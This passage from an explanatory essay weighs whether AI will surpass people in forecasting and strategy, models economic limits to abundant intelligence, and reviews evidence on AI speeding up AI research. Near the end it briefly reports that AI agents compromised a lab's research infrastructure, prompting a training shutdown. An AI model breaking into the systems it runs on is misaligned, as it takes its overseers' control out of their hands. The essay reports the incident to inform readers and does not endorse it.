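A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season.

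| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In a year, the bots went from clearly worse than the professionals to almost level with them. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means 59.8%.

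The conditions in the spring contest favored the professionals. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said. The best individual forecasters were still human in summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

In the spring Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks AI's great advantage is speed, because it can do a week of his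 research in half an hour. Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic for a question on Ethiopia.

So the prediction still holds, but only barely. None of these contests shows AI meaningfully ahead of a good human team, and many of their questions are about things like petrol prices rather than geopolitics. We would expect two nearly tied seasons if people were close to the limit, but also if AI were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level in 2026.

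### How much better could a forecaster be?

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander treats the prediction as a test case. If AI plateaus near the level of the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

Daniel Reeves, a researcher on prediction markets, thinks AI will level off. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for American football and 6% more accurate for box-office revenue. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, for example by capping team spending on players. The markets in that study beat guessing 50% every time by about 0.04 Brier points, compared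 with about 0.13 for Metaculus professionals on their questions.

Alexander then makes three guesses about the ceiling, using a scale on which the professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight would score 100:

- 56, if AI improves on the best people as much as prediction markets improved on simple models
- 65, if it improves on them as much as the best forecasting team has improved on ordinary professionals
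- 85, if people are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from perfect chess, where an engine can now give up more than two pawns and still match a top player

Suppose a market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen. By Alexander's calculation, these ideal forecasters would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. Each guess is based on some other kind of progress, and none measures how predictable world events are. But they illustrate how an AI could be far better than any person by the standards of the field and still be unsure about most things.

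Results with real money are harder to judge. The founder of Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes this, but successful traders are much more likely than unsuccessful ones to talk about their results. The founder doesn't expect to repeat that return, because the AI has already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs now compete for the rest.

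The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did no better than the market, whose prices it relied on heavily. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters were more confident than either, giving the cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. That is a difference of less than 0.01 Brier points on one decision, and there are only about eight decisions a year, so it will take a long time to learn who forecasts better.

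A strategist also needs conditional forecasts. Knowing what a rival will do if you cut your prices first is more useful than knowing whether it will probably cut its own. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because a company either cuts its prices or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

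### Would a strategic genius win?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but doubt that it will have a large advantage in long-range strategy. They argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. Past some horizon, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so a brilliant ten-year plan may be hardly better than a sensible one.

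Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, whose work people can judge piece by piece. They think the fully automated company would have little or no advantage, since the human executive can use AI for everything except choosing long-term goals.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, doctors about 1.2 and mayors about 0.6. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, or about three standard deviations above average.

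But intelligence may well help people run larger companies, even if boards also choose leaders for their confidence, experience or family. In the same figures, heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 above average, those with 25 to 249 scored 0.6, and those with 250 or more scored 0.85. These scores all come from Swedes, so they can't show how useful an intelligence far outside the human range would be.

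Lee thinks chess has misled people because its rules are simple and both players see the whole board, so more computing power always helps. He argues that running an army or a company depends on facts scattered among millions of people, and often on facts nobody has until they try something. Thomas Edison, for example, tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament. Lee therefore expected many specialised AIs, each strong where its owner has good data, and none able to dominate.

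When Lee put the point about trial and error to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that a cleverer designer could choose designs that need less of it. For example, Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. A strategist can similarly choose a plan that works under many conditions instead of one that depends on a precise forecast.

The same general-purpose models now lead in mathematics, programming and much of science, which counts against Lee's prediction of specialised AIs. Specialised systems are ahead in forecasting, but Alexander estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind. Lee is still right that much of the knowledge that decides a contest, such as a rival's secret plans, is not in any model's training data.

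People who think AI could dominate don't need it to see ten years ahead. A small advantage can be enough if it applies to many decisions. Suppose a trader can find events that the market prices at 50% but that really happen 54% of the time. The fastest way to grow the money is to bet 8% of it each time, which multiplies it by an average factor of about

1.08^0.54 × 0.92^0.46 ≈ 1.0032

per bet. Someone who finds 50 such bets a year ends up with about 17% more money. An AI that finds 1,000 ends up with about 25 times as much, though its judgement of each event is no better. The calculation ignores fees and assumes that prices don't adjust, and in practice the growth would slow as competitors noticed the same bets.

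In open-world strategy, an AI's speed and ability to be copied matter more than genius. A forecast that Alexander bought from FutureSearch drew on 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8, while a human team might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. Copies of one AI could also run every department of a company without the rivalries that make human managers hide things from each other.

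But copies of an AI share its mistakes, so anyone who finds a trick like Pelrine's can use it against all of them. Adding more AIs to a team doesn't automatically improve its judgment either. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the top ten alone, because the weaker bots lowered its score.

Barak and Edelman would answer that people can have fast AI helpers too. That is a good answer when the person in charge has time to think. A company deciding whether to buy a competitor loses little if its chief executive takes a week. In electronic trading or missile defence, waiting for human approval can mean losing, so people set the goals beforehand and leave individual decisions to machines.

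Researchers could turn the comparison between the two companies into an experiment by giving human and AI managers the same money and AI tools and randomly assigning them to small businesses. The experiment would have to be large because luck has so much influence on how a business performs. If annual growth typically varies by 30 percentage points from one business to another, and AI managers raise growth by five points, the experiment would need about 580 businesses in each group to detect the difference reliably. It would also have to run for several years to test long-range strategy, and during that time the AI used by competing companies would keep improving.

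## How far do the hard domains hold back everything else?

If an AI plans a delivery company's routes better, each van can deliver more parcels, but once the routes are perfect, the company has to buy more vans to deliver more. Planning and vans are *complements*, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. If the hard domains are like the vans, they could hold back the economy even if AI does everything else superbly.

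### A model with two sectors

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), neuroscientist Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu build a model of the whole economy around this idea. They wanted to understand why many AI researchers expect explosive growth while many economists expect much more ordinary growth.

They divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people can do remotely, such as writing software. The physical sector covers work that needs machines, bodies or somebody's presence. Surgery and classroom teaching therefore count as physical, however much thought they take. Total output is

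Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where P is what the physical sector produces, I is what the intelligence sector produces, and τ is the weight of the physical sector. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express it as the *elasticity of substitution*,

σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

An elasticity of 0.5 means that if intelligence becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical work, companies use only about 5% more of it relative to physical work.

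With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2PI/(P + I).

If P and I are both 1, output is 1. If P stays at 1, raising I to 10 lifts output to 1.82, and raising I to 100 lifts it to 1.98. Output can't exceed 2, however much intelligence grows. The physical sector's share of total income rises from 50% to 91% by the time I reaches 10, because whatever stays scarce becomes more expensive.

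The result depends heavily on the elasticity. This table keeps P at 1 and the weights equal.

| Elasticity | Output when I = 10 | Output when I = 1,000 | Output with unlimited I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | No limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, which Kording and Marinescu call "intelligence saturation". But at 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the starting level, which wouldn't reassure someone worried about explosive growth. The elasticity has to be well below 1 for the ceiling to matter soon, so it is not enough to show that physical work and intelligence are complements.

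The ceiling also depends on the physical sector's weight. About 30% of American workers need to use their feet or legs in their jobs, which is one of Kording and Marinescu's measures of physical work. If the physical sector's weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 3.3.

Wages can rise or fall in this model. As AI takes over remote work, output rises and physical workers become more productive, but office workers who lose their jobs also crowd into physical jobs. With Kording and Marinescu's baseline numbers, wages rise at first and then fall. If the supply of AI also doubles every six months, wages keep rising and eventually level off.

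### How easily can thinking replace things?

Nobody has measured the elasticity between the two sectors. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, a middle estimate of how easily American manufacturers can replace labour with capital, because they consider capital more like the physical input and labour more like intelligence. This is a rough stand-in, since factory workers also do physical work, and an estimate of how factories respond to ordinary wage differences may not hold when intelligence becomes a thousand times more plentiful. In *Intelligence saturation*, a plainer account of the model, Kording says that researchers could and should measure the elasticity.

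The history of computing provides some indirect evidence. Computing power has doubled roughly every two years for decades, but information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. That fits a low elasticity of substitution, but it also fits the simpler explanation that spreadsheets and databases could do only a small part of people's thinking.

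Early studies of chatbots have the same problem. Danish workers who used them saved about 3% of their time. In late 2024, American users reported saving 5.4% of theirs, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers. Those chatbots couldn't finish a day's work alone, so the studies show little about what happens when AI can.

The elasticity can also change with technology. Video calls replaced many business trips that would have used aircraft and hotels. Virtual substitution worked badly in schools, where American districts that taught remotely during the pandemic had significantly worse results than others. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the ceiling.

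### Building more of what is scarce

Kording and Marinescu mostly hold the physical side fixed, which is probably the assumption most likely to fail. In the worked example above, doubling P raises output from 1 to 1.33 when I is 1, but from 1.82 to 3.33 when I is 10. AI therefore makes vans, robots and laboratories much more profitable to own, so investors will want to build more of them.

Once intelligence is abundant, output grows about as fast as the physical side of the economy does. American businesses' capital grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it about every 21 years. If AI could raise that rate to 20%, capital would double in less than four years. The physical side would still limit growth, but the economy would grow faster than any large country's ever has.

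Robots are the obvious way to automate physical work. Kording and Marinescu are doubtful because the average industrial robot took 30 years to fall in price from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. If robot prices halved every six months, the rate they give for AI, the same fall would take about 14 months. A reader of Kording's essay replied that robots may be held back more by a lack of intelligence than by their hardware. A robot arm that can only weld would be worth much more if better software let it also pack boxes and sort laundry, even at the same price.

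The reader's objection is strong, though it has limits. Better software can't make a robot arm stronger, and a robot that builds robots still needs metal, electricity and somewhere to work. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith is more hopeful and points out that cheap batteries arrived at about the same time as capable AI. He adds that a robot needn't carry its own intelligence, since a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

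Automated laboratories ease the experimental bottleneck in science. A laboratory that runs day and night has 168 working hours a week instead of about 40, and it can run many experiments at once. Suppose a chemist wants to find the best of 1,000 recipes, and each takes a day to test. Testing them all would take almost three years with one furnace, but ten days with 100. The chemist would then have little need to choose carefully which recipe to try next.

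But extra furnaces help little when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, and they can't speed up a drug trial.

### A hundred million copies

The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, whereas companies can add copies of an AI by building data centres. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city on Earth. He expects something like another industrial revolution, though not infinite output.

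According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Google DeepMind report from June 2026 describes a scenario in which 1,000 copies of a human-level AI multiply tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years. Together, the copies could amount to a superintelligence even if none of them was smarter than a person.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, copies are simply more I, so they run into the same ceiling as smarter AI. A single project has a similar limit. Suppose that 5% of the work has to happen in a fixed order, one step at a time, while n copies can share the rest equally. The project then goes

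1 / (0.05 + 0.95/n)

times faster. A hundred copies make it about 17 times faster, and 100 million make it 20 times faster.

That calculation makes copies look less useful than they are, because they don't all have to work on the same thing. A hundred million copies could staff a million projects with a hundred copies each. It's harder to know whether there are a million projects worth doing and enough equipment for them. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* concludes that a million Einsteins working on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. But when everyone is waiting for the one colleague who understands some part of the project, an AI team, unlike a human team, can copy that colleague.

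### Going round a blocked field

A field that stays hard slows the economy only if other work depends on it. Physicists could go another century without a theory of quantum gravity, and factories would be no less productive. Engineers still have no complete theory of turbulence, but they build safe aircraft by testing models in wind tunnels and running simulations. If chemists can't improve a battery, a carmaker can make the car lighter.

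OpenAI saw a small example of this in August 2026, when it restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure computers. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used for one kind of Astra training fell by 59%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. The figures don't show whether the replacement experiments were as useful.

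Some goals can't be reached without progress in a hard domain such as biology. Someone with Alzheimer's disease needs a treatment that works in the brain, and better software or cheaper cars are no substitute.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

A speed-up would matter most in AI research, because it would make later speed-ups easier. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some experts expect automated AI research to speed up progress sharply, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

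The computer scientist Ed Felten made one of the clearest arguments against an explosion in a 2018 post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. Felten noticed that computer chess had improved in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, measured in Elo points, while computing power and the efficiency of chess programs had both grown exponentially. Designing better machines might be like that too. If so, the amount of intelligence gained each year would be proportional only to the logarithm of the intelligence a machine already has:

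dI/dt = k log I.

Under this rule, I grows roughly like T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linearly. A system at level 1,000 that gains 10 points a year would gain only 20 a year by the time it reached a million.

The logarithm gives the yearly gain, not the percentage growth. This table compares three rules for a system that starts at level 10 and initially gains one point a year.

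| The yearly gain is proportional to | Level after 50 years |
|---|---|
| The logarithm of intelligence (Felten) | About 90 |
| Intelligence itself | About 1,500 |
| Intelligence times its logarithm | About 590 million |

In the last row, the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm, which leads to an explosion. Felten doesn't claim to know which rule is right, but he finds his own plausible and argues that people who predict an explosion have to explain why his rule is wrong.

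Felten's chess example is weak because Elo points are already a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Measures of overall AI progress show the same ambiguity. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and since September 2024 the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, up from 6 points a year for earlier kinds of models. But METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Whether progress looks linear depends on the measure, so Felten's straight line can't settle the matter.

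The opposing argument is that AI research gives fast feedback. An AI researcher can change a training method, run a small experiment and have a score within hours, without growing cells or recruiting patients. Judged by how easy it is to check results and practice, AI research should be among the easiest sciences for AI to learn.

Training a leading model takes a lot of time and hardware, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent researcher would make AI progress three times faster or a thousand times faster. If progress comes from many small steps that each need an experiment, the speedup will be closer to threefold. If people keep overlooking breakthroughs that could be inferred from existing data, it could be enormous.

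In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because researchers seldom publish ideas that fail, and the agents were measured against a single one that worked. Still, fast feedback was apparently not enough for the agents to match the human technique.

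### What the companies report

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI work for every day of human work. But people still chose what to work on, and they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

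If a day of AI work is worth as much as a day of human work, which is a generous assumption, the amount of thinking has grown to 4.1 times what people did alone. With computing power fixed, equal weights on thinking and computing power, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, research output would rise by only 61%. Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research, and OpenAI's computing power has grown a lot. Even so, OpenAI expects the tasks AI is worst at to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and it says computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

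OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), shows how uneven the progress is. In October, agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' bills reached $23,000 a day.

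Even if AI could instantly do 46% of a researcher's work, the whole job would go only about 1.9 times faster. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep the ones they expect AI to fail at.

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concluded that AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

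The statements may be compatible. If each advance in AI is harder to find than the last, a company might need increasing help from AI just to keep improving at the same pace. Alternatively, things may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or an executive with new models to sell may have given a more enthusiastic account than the one in the safety report.

Outsiders have trouble checking how much AI speeds up AI R&D. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

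So far, AI has made parts of AI research much faster, but research as a whole at most somewhat faster. The two-sector model would predict this, but the early stages of an explosion would look the same, before AI had learned the remaining tasks. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

### Dangers that need no new science

If progress in some sciences stays slow, the dangers that depend on them will arrive late, along with the benefits. A weapon based on unknown physics can't be built until somebody discovers the physics. But many dangerous abilities don't require a discovery in any hard domain. For example, the flaws that let hackers into a computer are already in its software, and finding them takes only reading and testing.

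OpenAI had this problem in its own systems. On 20 July it shut down part of its training system after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for about two weeks. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety rules. Mass fraud, surveillance and political persuasion are also possible with existing knowledge, and cheap copies of AI systems make all three easier.

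Bottlenecks can even help an attacker when the attack needs only intelligence but the defence has to wait for people and equipment. An AI might find a flaw in a hospital's computers in minutes, while the hospital needs weeks to test a repair and install it on machines it can't switch off.

AI safety research may have a similar disadvantage, since AI is better at fixing faults that a benchmark can measure than at judging research proposals. If gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in trustworthiness, automated research will speed up progress on capability more. OpenAI says it can't assume that safety will keep pace.

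A slow transition would still be safer than a sudden one. Second Thoughts expects AI to stay only modestly ahead of people for years, which would give people time to practise managing it and to learn from accidents. How much they learn will depend partly on whether companies stop when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did in July, and on whether the accidents are small enough to recover from.
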